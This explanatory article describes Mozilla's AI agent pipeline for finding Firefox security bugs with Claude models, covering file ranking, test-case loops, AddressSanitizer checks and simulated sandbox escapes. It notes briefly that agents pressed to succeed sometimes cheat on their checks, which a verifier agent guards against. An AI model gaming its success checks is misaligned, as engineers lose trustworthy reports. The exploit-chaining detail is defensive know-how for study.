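# How Mozilla organized AI-driven bug hunting in Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview

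## What kinds of flaws was Mozilla looking for, and how were they found before?

Firefox is Mozilla's open-source web browser. In February 2026 Mozilla's engineers began using AI models to search its source code for security bugs, which are programming errors that could help an attacker. In April they released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 bugs identified by one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Through 2025 Mozilla had typically shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gave the figure of 271 the week of the release. On 7 May three of the engineers, Brian Grinstead, Christian Holler and Frederik Braun, described the work at length in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

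Mozilla classifies security bugs by their symptoms and doesn't require a working attack. Its engineers assume that somebody with enough time could exploit any of the more serious memory errors. Mozilla says this approach keeps them from wrongly dismissing a dangerous bug and lets them spend their time finding and fixing more bugs instead of building attacks.

### Memory errors

A browser downloads code from strangers and runs it immediately. Web pages can contain scripts, images, fonts and video, and Firefox has to interpret all of it, even on pages designed to break the browser. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox* puts Firefox at tens of thousands of files and tens of millions of lines of code.

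Much of that code is written in C++, which requires the programmer to reserve, track and free memory. C++ is fast, but it does little to stop a program from reading or writing in the wrong place in memory. Mozilla led the development of Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects most such mistakes, and uses it for parts of Firefox. But rewriting decades of C++ would mean stopping all other work, and Mozilla adds that Rust prevents only certain classes of bug, though these are very common.

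Five of the twelve sample bugs that Mozilla described in May are use-after-frees, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. By then the memory may hold other data, which the program can misread or corrupt. It is like a hotel guest who checks out but keeps a key, then comes back and rearranges the next guest's luggage, believing the room is still theirs.

In a program the sequence runs like this:

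1. The program reserves a block of memory for some object, such as part of a web page, and notes the block's address. The note is a pointer.
2. The page changes, the object is no longer necessary, and the program releases the block.
3. Some other part of the program still holds a copy of the pointer.
4. The program reserves memory for something new and happens to get the same block.
5. The old pointer comes into use again, and the program treats the new data as if it were the old object.

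The result depends on what now occupies the freed memory. MITRE's *CWE-416*, the entry for this error in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists crashes, corrupted data and leaks of sensitive information. At worst, the attacker's own code runs. Objects in C++ often contain the addresses of functions that the program will call later, so an attacker who can overwrite one of those addresses can choose what the program does next.

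One of Mozilla's examples is a 20-year-old bug in how Firefox handles XSLT, an old language for transforming documents. Firefox keeps a lookup table in memory while it processes a document. When one lookup triggered another inside it, Firefox could reorganise the table and release the old storage while a pointer into it was still in use. Each step is reasonable on its own, which helps explain why reviewers missed the bug for two decades.

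A related error is the out-of-bounds access, where a program has a valid block of memory but reads or writes past its end into adjacent memory.

### Processes and the sandbox

Mozilla's engineers have long assumed that they will miss some of these bugs, so they built Firefox to contain the damage. The browser runs as several programs, called processes, and the operating system keeps their memory separate. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model* describes what each process may do.

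Firefox gives each website its own content process, which interprets the page and runs its scripts. Because web content is untrusted, Firefox confines the process to a sandbox, a set of restrictions that prevent it from doing nearly everything else. The process cannot freely open the user's files or start other programs, and it cannot use the more dangerous functions of the operating system.

The parent process draws the browser's windows and controls the other processes. It has no sandbox and runs with the user's full privileges. When a content process needs a file or a device, it sends a message to the parent, which checks the request and either acts on it or refuses. The sandbox depends on these checks, since it would be useless if the parent granted every request.

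An attacker therefore usually has to chain bugs. Suppose a malicious page exploits a use-after-free in the code that lays out text. The attacker now controls one content process, for one site, but still cannot reach the user's documents. To reach them, the attacker needs a sandbox escape, a second bug that gives a compromised content process the powers of the parent. The operating system also has defences, such as randomising the memory addresses where programs are loaded, and bypassing those may take another bug. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) quotes Grinstead as saying that a single vulnerability, even a severe one, "is not enough to hack Firefox".

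Mozilla fixes even those bugs that would give an attacker only one step of a full attack. In another of its May examples, a compromised content process could send any image to the parent process as browser wallpaper, and the parent would decode it. That does no harm unless somebody also finds a bug in an image decoder, but Mozilla fixed the problem without waiting for one. For this reason, a count of security bugs, including the 271 here, is much larger than a count of ways to take over a computer.

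### Fuzzing, reading and bounties

Until 2026, Mozilla relied mainly on fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. *Fuzzing*, Mozilla's manual for its developers, describes two main forms. One takes valid data, such as an image file, and changes it at random. The other calls the browser's functions in random orders and combinations.

Either way, the fuzzer needs a sign that a fault has occurred, and crashes are unreliable. A program may misuse memory and keep running for a long time before it crashes, at a point far from the mistake. Mozilla therefore fuzzes test versions of Firefox that contain AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks every read and write in the program. It also replaces the standard functions that reserve and release memory so that it can track each block. Mozilla's *Address Sanitizer* describes how the tool prints an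 error and shuts the program down when a check fails. For a use-after-free, the error message also shows where the program released the memory, as Mozilla noted in an older blog post. According to the fuzzing manual, AddressSanitizer and related tools have found more than 1,000 bugs.

AddressSanitizer only sees code that actually runs, however, so everything depends on whether the fuzzer's inputs reach the faulty line. Often they do not. The manual lists several obstacles:

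- Testing the whole browser is the most realistic method and by far the slowest. Testing one component alone is fast, but it misses whatever happens between components.
- Many file formats contain a checksum, a number that has to match the rest of the file. Random changes break the match, and the program rejects the file before any interesting code runs.
- Some code runs only under rare conditions.
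- When several threads of a program run at once, a crash may depend on timing and never happen again. Developers find such bugs hard to work on, and some never get fixed.

The messages that Firefox's content and parent processes exchange through inter-process communication (IPC) are especially hard to test, and flaws in handling them can allow sandbox escapes. Mozilla's fuzzing team tried sending random messages to the receiving code in isolation. According to Mozilla's *Effectively Fuzzing the IPC Layer in Firefox* (2021), this found some security bugs, but even more crashes that occurred only because the test had skipped Firefox's normal start-up. The team proposed starting the real browser, opening a page, and testing from a snapshot of the parent process. Holler (2024), in *Snapshots for IPC Fuzzing*, reported that Mozilla had begun running such tests in production. The tests need a complex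 setup. Mozilla's *IPC Fuzzing with Snapshots* (2024) describes a fuzzer that launches an emulator, which launches a complete Linux system with Firefox inside it.

This narrowed the gap, but in May 2026 Mozilla still described sandbox escapes as "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing" and judged that AI analysis covered the area far more completely. The wallpaper bug suggests one reason. Nothing crashes when the parent decodes a harmless picture, so a fuzzer can't detect the problem. Somebody has to notice that the parent is trusting data it shouldn't. Fuzzers also missed bugs in ordinary page code. Another of the May examples needs only a tiny test page that combines a special setting for HTML table cells with more than 65,535 rows, which overflows a 16-bit field. Fuzzers missed it for years, since a random generator has little chance of combining the two.

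Skilled people who read the source code and reason about it can sometimes find flaws that fuzzers miss. Mozilla calls this method effective but slow, and few people do it well. Some of them work for Mozilla, and others are outsiders. Like many software makers, Mozilla runs a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report.

An attacker needs only one way in and can spend months of costly expert labour looking for it, while the defender has to cover everything. So Mozilla and its peers had quietly given up on eliminating exploits. They aimed instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford one, and even those attackers would hesitate to use it.

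### Bugzilla and CVEs

All reports, whatever their origin, go into Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug-tracking system, where each bug has a number and a page where engineers discuss it. Most of these pages are public. Mozilla restricts access to those about security bugs and ordinarily keeps the details private for several months after the fix, since some users are slow to update. Mozilla made an exception for the twelve sample reports of May because of the public interest.

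A CVE is a public identifier for a software vulnerability, used so that vendors, researchers and administrators know they are discussing the same flaw. An outside report normally gets its own CVE, but Mozilla groups the many bugs its own staff find under a few shared CVEs, known as rollups. Firefox 150 therefore has far fewer than 271 CVEs. Some browser makers issue no CVEs for bugs they find themselves.

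### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text, including code, to produce text in response to a prompt. Someone can paste part of Firefox's code into a chatbot and ask for security bugs, but nothing in this setup tests whether the bugs it reports are real.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model together with everything around it that lets it act. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The harness is the software that runs this loop. Hugging Face counts the instructions and tool descriptions separately, as scaffolding, while Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Mozilla's engineers use "harness" broadly, for the program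 that gives a model its instructions and tools and keeps it running until it succeeds or stops.

The most important tool for bug hunting is the ability to run Firefox itself. An agent that suspects a use-after-free can write a test case, usually a web page meant to trigger the bug on demand, then load it in a browser with AddressSanitizer and check the result.

### Cheap to write, slow to refute

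Without such a test, a wrong report takes almost no effort to send but a great deal of effort to check. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) reports, based on an interview with Grinstead, that Mozilla had spent months dealing with poor reports from people who pasted Firefox code into chatbots. The reports looked convincing at first glance, and an engineer had to work through each one to find out that it was wrong.

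The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool that runs inside phones, cars and televisions. In a February 2026 talk, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recalled a May 2025 report of a novel attack on curl. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the report included a demonstration and output from a debugging session, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg admitted to wasting far too much time on it. Finding something to report used to take effort, which kept the number of reports down. Once that effort was no longer needed, the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, and early in 2026 curl stopped paying bounties.

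*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives rough figures for the imbalance, using an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours of skilled work, which Contrast priced at $128,000. Contrast sells security software and has an interest in alarming numbers, but its estimate would have to be off by a factor of several hundred for the two costs to be equal.

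Better models have since shifted the complaint from worthless reports to the volume of credible ones. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports were no longer a problem at curl and that the confirmed share was back to 15 or 16 percent. Developers from many other projects, including Firefox, told him they saw the same trend. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and in May Stenberg described a flood of credible reports that kept coming however long he worked (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). A good report can take longer to assess than a bad one. In his October slides, Stenberg put the work at hours to days per issue, while the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the bug.

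Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that outside reports used to deserve special treatment because they contained scarce insight, but maintainers can now run the same models as the reporters. The hard part, Valsorda argues, is working out which findings are real, and attackers probably face the same task. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that started with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked reports for six projects.

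A test case shifts much of this work back to the sender, because the recipient can run it to see whether the bug occurs. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, the reports Anthropic sent to Mozilla in February 2026 stood out because each came with a minimal test case, and Mozilla's engineers began landing fixes within hours.

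## Why did Mozilla build its own AI bug-hunting system?

### Early trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5

Well before 2026, Mozilla's engineers asked language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 (released in 2024) to look for vulnerabilities in high-risk parts of Firefox. The models read the code without running it. Mozilla saw some promise in the results, but they included too many false positives for the method to be used on a large scale.

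A model that only reads code has to guess whether a suspected bug can actually occur. For example, a function may use a pointer to memory that another part of the program might already have released. This is a bug only if the memory can be released before the function uses it, and a check in a distant file may prevent that. The work of ruling out wrong reports grows with the amount of code. One wrong report for every ten files would be tolerable in a trial on a hundred files, but it would mean thousands of them across Firefox's tens of thousands of files.

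### Anthropic's search with Claude Opus 4.6

The method that changed this came from Anthropic. In late 2025 its Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, was running out of hard tests because Claude Opus 4.5 could do nearly all the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The team turned to Firefox because it is complex and unusually well tested (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*).

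They first asked Claude to find already published vulnerabilities in earlier versions of Firefox. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, which surprised the team. But it might have found them only because its training data described them, so the team then asked it to look for unreported bugs in the current version.

Anthropic's researchers started with the JavaScript engine, which runs scripts from web pages, because it constantly handles untrusted code and can be analysed separately from the rest of Firefox. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free memory bug. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine running the latest release of Firefox, and two colleagues then confirmed it too. The team filed the bug in Bugzilla with a description and a proposed patch that Claude had written and the team had checked.

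While the researchers did all this for one bug, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

By the end of the project, Claude had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and Anthropic had submitted 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for them and rated 14 as high severity, meaning that normal use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Mozilla's (2026) security advisory for Firefox 148 also credits Anthropic's team with seven moderate-severity bugs and one low-severity bug. Nine of the 22 were in the JavaScript engine. The others were in code for page structure, sound and video, images, storage and networking, so the method worked outside the component where it began. Thirteen of the 22 were use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory it has already freed.

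Mozilla patched 73 high-severity or critical Firefox bugs in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *How Anthropic's Claude Helped Mozilla Improve Firefox's Security*. That is about six a month, so Anthropic's 14 were more than two months' worth.

The remaining 90 or so reports described bugs that Mozilla did not treat as security problems. Some were assertion failures. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that should always be true at that point, and a test version of the program stops if the condition is false. Mozilla noted that fuzzers also find many bugs of this sort, but Claude found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had never found in years of running on Firefox.

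### January or February?

Published accounts differ on when the two-week search took place. The Hacker News (2026) and the Wall Street Journal put it in January 2026, while PPC Land puts it in February. A chart from Anthropic also dates Opus 4.6's discovery of the 22 vulnerabilities to February.

The chart is weak evidence of when Claude found the vulnerabilities, because Anthropic probably counted them in the month when Mozilla published them. The chart shows 52 CVEs for February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox*, and the Firefox 148 advisory of 24 February alone contains 51.

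Mozilla's own account better supports February, since its engineers wrote in May that Anthropic had sent the first set of issues in February. Grinstead also told Axios in early March that Anthropic had made contact "a few weeks ago". Claude was still searching when Mozilla received the first report, so the search probably began in January and most of the reports arrived in February. Neither company's post gives the exact days. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February.

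### Why Mozilla asked for the findings in bulk

Mozilla's developers answered the first report quickly and asked for a call. The Wall Street Journal reported that Grinstead said, "What else do you have? Send us more." After a technical discussion and a few more bugs that Anthropic had checked by hand, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything at once, even if it hadn't validated each crash or wasn't confident that the crash mattered for security.

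This was an odd request from an organisation burdened by worthless AI reports, but these reports came with test cases, so Mozilla's engineers could check them quickly themselves. Anthropic's checks had become the bottleneck, and they partly duplicated work that Mozilla would do anyway.

Mozilla was also better able to judge which crashes were dangerous. Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledged that anyone searching another organisation's software can miss a fact about the code that invalidates a finding. Mozilla explained how it triages bugs and which test cases it cared about, and Anthropic adjusted what it sent.

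The Firefox team named three things that made it trust the reports:

- **Minimal test cases.** Each was cut down to little more than what triggers the bug, which makes the crash quick to reproduce and its cause easier to find.
- **Detailed proofs of concept.** These demonstrate the flaw in practice, so that an engineer can follow how it comes about.
- **Candidate patches.** A proposed fix points to the lines that the reporter believes are at fault. Mozilla wrote its own fixes for these bugs, so the patches were useful mainly as a diagnosis.

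The reports were good, but their volume was a strain on Mozilla. Grinstead told Axios that Mozilla brought in several engineering teams and handled the reports much like a security incident in order to file and triage more than 100 bugs and fix most of them. Some fixes took until Firefox 150 in April, which included three more CVEs that Mozilla credited directly to Anthropic's team, for bugs the team had sent a couple of months earlier.

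### Reasons to continue the search in-house

Mozilla built its own system instead of waiting for Anthropic to send more bug reports. In its post of 6 March, Mozilla explained why it expected to find many more bugs. Firefox had been through decades of fuzzing, static analysis and security review, and the model still found many unknown bugs. Mozilla compared this to the early days of fuzzing, when a new technique exposed old mistakes that earlier techniques had missed. It concluded that widely used software probably contained a large backlog of bugs that had just become discoverable.

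Attackers could now find these bugs too. Mozilla said it aimed to find and fix them first, and an experiment by Anthropic suggested that defenders had some time. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities the team had submitted to Mozilla and asked it to build working attacks that could read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two working attacks. Both worked only in a test environment where the team had removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox. Anthropic estimated that finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, but warned that this gap was unlikely to last long because models were improving so fast.

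Mozilla also had a practical reason to build its own system. An agent that searches for memory errors needs a build of Firefox that reports them, a way to load test pages into it, and many machines to run it on, and Mozilla already had all of these for fuzzing. Grinstead told Vo that the existing tools gave the agent a reliable signal of success or failure. Lenny's Newsletter lists earlier investment in fuzzing and developer tools among the reasons some teams are far ahead of others.

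An outside team also can't see most of Mozilla's restricted bug reports, so it can't reliably tell which flaws Mozilla has already found. Mozilla's engineers can compare each new finding with those reports and pass it straight to the people who maintain the code.

### From one terminal to many machines

Mozilla built its harness after fixing the first set of bugs that Anthropic reported. By 6 March it had already started using AI analysis in its internal security work, so the first experiments probably date from late February or the first days of March.

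Most importantly, unlike the systems in the trials with GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, the new system could test suspected bugs in a running browser. According to Vo, Mozilla's rule was to count a report only if the agent had triggered the failure. The model was also better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code. But by keeping most speculative reports from reaching engineers, the rule directly addressed the problem that had stopped the earlier trials.

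The team began with small experiments in which Opus 4.6 looked for sandbox escapes. These bugs are hard to find by reading code, because the reader has to work out how code in two processes interacts and which data passing between them an attacker might control. Sandbox escapes were also new compared with Anthropic's results. The Firefox 148 advisory gives that label to five bugs, all from two other researchers, and to none of Anthropic's 22.

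Opus 4.6 nonetheless found what Mozilla called "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities of this kind. Mozilla has not published how many the model found in these first experiments.

At first the engineers watched each run live in a terminal. They could see what the agent tried and where it went wrong, then change the prompt or the harness's logic before the next run. The prompts were simple. In Mozilla's summary, they told the model that there was a bug in a certain part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. Most of the later development went into the software around the prompts.

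The team moved to parallel runs only after the supervised ones worked well, because nobody can watch hundreds of runs at once. It ran each job on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and discarded the machine afterward. Each machine searched one file and wrote its findings to shared storage. Because the machines were separate, a crash or broken build on one did not affect the others.

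More findings then meant more work choosing targets, recognising duplicates, tracking and triaging bugs, and getting fixes released. Mozilla calls the whole process a pipeline, and its engineers revised it many times with the Firefox developers who received the bugs. Mozilla thinks a harness might transfer to another project, but that the pipeline depends on how each project stores its code, tests it and handles reports.

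The results were visible before the public knew that Mozilla was using Mythos Preview on Firefox. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), published on 14 April, reported that Mozilla's staff had found dozens more vulnerabilities after Anthropic's dozen or so, and had fixed them in later updates. The newsletter doesn't say how they were found, so some may have come from fuzzing or from people reading code. Firefox's security fixes had risen from the usual 20 to 30 a month to more than 60 in both February and March, though Anthropic's reports account for part of the February increase.

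The same newsletter mentions that outsiders were also sending a growing number of AI-assisted reports to Mozilla's bug bounty program, which was changing its rewards to favour new findings and the most serious classes of bug.

### The arrival of Claude Mythos Preview

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited its release to "critical industry partners" because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities. Later that month, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) recounted that critics had wondered whether the limited release was caution or publicity. Mozilla was already working with Anthropic and had the chance to try an early version on Firefox.

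By then Mozilla had a pipeline that worked with Opus 4.6. Its engineers could swap in Claude Mythos Preview with very little effort and keep the machines, the tests and the route to the developers. Mozilla found that a better model improved several stages of the pipeline at once. It was better at spotting potential bugs and building test cases to prove them. It also gave the engineer who had to write the fix a better explanation of what was wrong and how serious it was.

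Some of the resulting fixes shipped in a minor update, Firefox 149.0.2, and most shipped in Firefox 150. Mozilla announced the total of 271 on 21 April. Two months earlier the total for Opus 4.6 had been 22, although the two searches differed in much more than the model. Mozilla wrote that a single such bug would have been a "red-alert" in 2025, and described the team's first reaction to so many as vertigo. Its engineers had to put other work aside to keep up.

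The announcement gave the total but few details of the method. Grinstead, Holler and Braun described the method on 7 May and released the twelve sample bug reports, hoping the reports would support their assessment of the models and persuade other projects to start similar work. They attributed the improvement in AI bug reports, which had once been worthless, to more capable models and to their own better techniques for directing the models and filtering the output. By then, more than 100 people had contributed code to the effort.

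## How does the system choose code and search it?

Mozilla's post of 7 May outlines the search: one file per machine, a simple instruction to find a bug, and a special rule for sandbox escapes. Much of the detail comes from interviews with Brian Grinstead. Vo's write-up of a podcast interview covers how files are ranked, which tools the agent has, and how many attempts one of the sample bugs took. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* quotes Grinstead on how Mozilla contains the altered copies of Firefox that some searches produce.

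### Ranking the files

An agent can't usefully search all of Firefox at once. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a single search may involve many rounds of writing a test page, running it and studying the result. Mozilla therefore has a model score the files first, which takes much less computation than searching them because the model only reads each file and answers two questions.

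The prompt, as Grinstead recalled it in the podcast, tells the model that it is a security expert and describes three kinds of file:

- C++ files contain much of the code that does the browser's work, and most of the risk of memory errors.
- IPDL files define the messages that Firefox's processes may send one another.
- Web IDL files define the objects and functions that scripts on a web page can use.

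According to Vo, the prompt also includes Mozilla's guidance on classifying security bugs. The model then gives each file one score for how likely it is to contain a memory error and another for how easily a web page can reach its code. Large files such as `document.cpp` rank at the top because they are complex and web pages use them directly.

These scores are only guesses about where to look. Mozilla wastes some computing time if a score is too high, but a bug may stay in Firefox without anyone noticing the mistake if it is too low. ChatPRD's *Use an LLM as a Security Judge to Prioritize Codebase Analysis*, a guide from Vo's website based on the interview, warns that a model may react to alarming file names instead of what the code does, or overlook a critical file because it seems ordinary. The guide offers this as general advice and doesn't attribute either problem to Mozilla.

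The two questions also favour certain bugs. The wallpaper flaw came from misplaced trust, so a question about memory errors would not help find it. Code in the parent process might score low on the second question if a web page can reach it only through a content process, even though sandbox escapes depend on such code. The IPDL files may help, since they show where messages cross between processes. Neither the May post nor Vo explains whether Mozilla ranks files differently when it looks for sandbox escapes.

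Mozilla then adjusts the ranking using records of earlier runs. Vo mentions two factors, whether those runs found duplicates and whether agents have already explored the file heavily, so Mozilla evidently searches some files more than once. Repeated searches can help because a model's output varies and a second run may pursue a different idea. Once new runs find only known bugs, the machines are more useful on other files.

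The May post says Mozilla chooses targets using a mix of human judgement and automated signals, but it doesn't say what the engineers consider. It adds that a target can be a single function instead of a whole file, and that Mozilla plans to scan new patches too. A cluster of bugs is probably one reason to return to a component. The 20-year-old XSLT flaw, for example, was one of several high-severity bugs that Mozilla fixed in that area.

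The following example is invented. It multiplies scores from 1 to 10, but neither the May post nor Vo gives Mozilla's actual scale or formula.

| Invented file | Likelihood of a memory error | Ease of reaching it from a web page | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table layout | 7 | 9 | 63 |
| Video decoder | 8 | 7 | 56 |
| Update installer | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The update installer is the most likely of the three to contain a memory error, but it comes last because a web page has almost no way to reach it. On the scores alone, the table layout file would go first. But if agents have already searched it 20 times, the last six runs found only bugs already in Bugzilla, and the video decoder has had a single run, the decoder moves ahead. If a colleague then rewrites one function in the table layout file, an engineer who knows about the change can add that function to the list as a separate target, because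 the earlier searches did not cover the new code.

### One target per machine

The May post doesn't say how many of the single-file virtual machines run at the same time. Each machine has a full copy of Firefox's source code, so the agent can start with the target file and also open code elsewhere in the browser that the file's functions call.

The May post calls the shared storage for findings a "bucket", a common term for a cloud storage container, but Grinstead told Help Net Security that findings go into an internal database. Mozilla may use both, for example by keeping test cases in one and records in the other.

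Destroying the machine after each run ensures that every search starts with a clean copy of Firefox. An agent may change the browser's code during its work, and if those changes carried over to the next search, an agent might report a bug that exists only in the altered copy.

Agents on separate machines may duplicate work. Two agents can start from different files and find the same bug, so Mozilla has to compare their results afterwards.

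### Telling the agent that there is a bug

Mozilla built the agent with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's software kit for making agents. In the prompt, Mozilla tells the agent that the file contains a bug, although nobody knows whether it does. ChatPRD's *Build an AI Agentic Harness for Automated Security Bug Hunting* calls this claim a "creative lie".

A model asked whether a file has a bug can skim the code, reply that it looks fine and stop. The lie that there is a bug means the agent has to keep looking after a failed attempt.

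This prompt pushes the model to invent a bug, so it would be a bad idea with a chatbot that only reads code. Mozilla can use it because the agent has to trigger the failure in a running browser, and an invented bug normally won't crash Firefox. The pressure to succeed sometimes leads agents to cheat, so a second agent, the verifier, checks their results.

### The search loop

As Vo describes it, a typical search goes like this:

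1. The agent reads the target file and traces how content from a web page could reach the code.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, for example that one function could release an object while another is still using it.
3. It writes a test case, usually an HTML page, designed to cause that failure.
4. It runs the page in a version of Firefox with AddressSanitizer and reads the result.
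5. If nothing went wrong, the agent revises the hypothesis or the page and tries again.
6. If the browser crashed, the harness saves the exact page that caused it.

A failed attempt is useful because it shows that the agent misunderstood the code or that the page did not create the right conditions. Anthropic's team relied on similar feedback in its earlier search of Firefox. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude works best when it can check its work with another tool, because it can then keep improving an attempt until it succeeds.

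Like the agent, some fuzzers use the results of each test to choose what to try next. But fuzzers don't start from an explanation of how the code works, and they make up for that by trying far more inputs than an agent could. The agent designs each input to test a particular idea about the code.

Grinstead told Help Net Security that if a test doesn't trigger AddressSanitizer, "you tell the agent to keep working until it does". If the agent followed this literally, it would never stop searching a file without bugs. The harness presumably limits time, cost or attempts, but the May post doesn't mention a limit.

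### The agent's tools

Vo lists a copy of the Firefox source code, a terminal for running commands, commands for building the browser and programs that run the agent's tests. Mozilla has also published a package of tools for this kind of work. PyPI's *Firefox security audit MCP tools*, the package's page on a site that distributes Python software, lists ten:

- Three run tests. One loads a test case in Firefox with AddressSanitizer, one runs a script in the JavaScript engine alone, and one runs a small test of NSS, the library that Firefox uses for encrypted connections.
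- Two build software from source code, one for Firefox and one for NSS.
- One packages a test case together with the browser settings it needs.
- Four search Bugzilla and retrieve bug reports, comments and attachments.

The separate test for the JavaScript engine saves time because the agent doesn't have to start a whole browser to test a script that needs only the engine. The build tools let the agent test a version of Firefox it has changed. After a browser test, the agent learns whether Firefox crashed and receives a message, along with the crash log if one is available. The log can help it work out whether the failure was the one it predicted.

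The Bugzilla tools run separately from the others and need their own access key, so users of the package can let an agent run tests without giving it access to bug reports. The package resembles the tools Vo describes, but it's unclear from PyPI whether Mozilla used exactly these ten in the spring search.

### The `<legend>` bug

Web developers use the HTML element `<legend>` to put a caption, such as "Delivery address", on a group of form fields. Firefox had a bug in this element for 15 years. Grinstead used the bug as an example in the podcast, and according to Vo, the agent needed fourteen tries to reproduce it.

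Mozilla's one-line summary helps explain why it took so long. The bug occurs only when a test page carefully combines unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. The summary names three of the features involved:

- Recursion depth limits. Recursion means that a function calls itself, for example to work through page elements nested inside one another. Each call uses some memory, so the browser has to stop at a certain depth.
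- Expando properties, which are extra pieces of data that a script attaches to an existing object.
- Cycle collection, which Firefox uses to find groups of objects that refer to one another but that nothing else needs, so that it can release their memory.

None of these has much to do with captions. A person reviewing the code for `<legend>` would have little reason to think of all three, and a fuzzer would have to combine them in the right way by chance. The agent could read the code for each feature, write a page that combined them, and change the page when Firefox didn't crash. It made 13 unsuccessful attempts. Vo doesn't describe what changed between attempts.

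Vo attributes the result to persistence rather than brilliance, noting that the agents keep trying long after a person would usually stop. Persistence clearly mattered, but 13 random changes to a web page would almost certainly not have produced this combination. The agent also had to understand enough about distant parts of Firefox to use its failures to get closer to a working test. Grinstead chose to show this one bug, so we can't infer from it how many attempts a typical search takes.

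### Altering Firefox to test for sandbox escapes

The search has to work differently for sandbox escapes, which start from a content process that an attacker already controls. Such an attacker could ignore the limits that the process's code places on what a web page can make it send to the parent process. An ordinary web page is a poor test for these bugs because it runs in an intact content process, where those limits still apply.

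Mozilla lets the model change Firefox's source code so that the content process behaves as if an attacker controlled it. Otherwise, the agent would first have to find and exploit another bug to take over that process, which would be a lot of work and reveal nothing about the parent process. The May post sets one condition: the changed code may run only in the content process.

Suppose a web page can request one of ten icons from the parent process. The content process checks that the number is between 1 and 10 before passing it on, so no page can request icon 11. To simulate an attacker, the agent removes this check and makes the content process request icon 11. If the parent rejects the request, its defences worked. If it reads past the end of its list of icons, the agent has found a memory error in the parent that might help an attacker escape the sandbox.

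The agent may not remove a check from the parent process. An attacker can't change that process's code before escaping the sandbox, so a test that relied on such a change wouldn't show that an escape is possible.

The simulation is fair because it gives the agent no power that the attacker would lack. An attacker who controls a content process can already make it run any instructions, and rewriting its code has the same effect. The two processes share much of Firefox's code, so if the agent changes a shared function, it has to make sure that the change takes effect only in the content process. Mozilla's bug bounty program has similar rules, so outside researchers may make the same assumption when they report a sandbox escape.

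The agent used other kinds of simulation in two more of Mozilla's May examples. In one, it changed Firefox's colour picker to imitate a user choosing a colour, because an automated test could not otherwise make the selection. In the other, it imitated a malicious DNS server by intercepting the functions Firefox used to look up an address. DNS servers translate website names into numerical addresses. Both simulations are reasonable, since real users choose colours and a real attacker could run a malicious DNS server.

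### Containing the altered copies

Grinstead told Help Net Security that the altered code never enters the official Firefox source code and that Mozilla uses it only to produce bug reports. The virtual machines are isolated and cannot publish an agent's changes.

Some of the altered code can remain in the bug report, because an engineer may need it to reproduce the problem. Grinstead said that Mozilla does not publish these changes outside its bug tracker, where it normally restricts access to security reports.

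The isolation can't be complete, because the system has to exchange text with the model and send findings to storage. Help Net Security doesn't describe the limits on network access. The altered copies pose little danger to Firefox users, who would have to install one to be affected. Anyone can already modify Firefox, since its source code is public. The bug reports are more sensitive because they describe flaws Mozilla hasn't fixed yet and include working test cases.

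## How does the system tell a real flaw from a false alarm?

Mozilla's system checks a suspected bug twice before an engineer sees it. First, the agent that found the bug must trigger it in a running browser. A second agent, the verifier, then examines how the first agent did so.

### AddressSanitizer as the test of success

The first check uses AddressSanitizer, the tool that stops a test version of Firefox when the browser misuses memory. Grinstead told Help Net Security that memory errors are especially easy to confirm because "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". If the agent's test page doesn't trigger it, the agent has to keep working.

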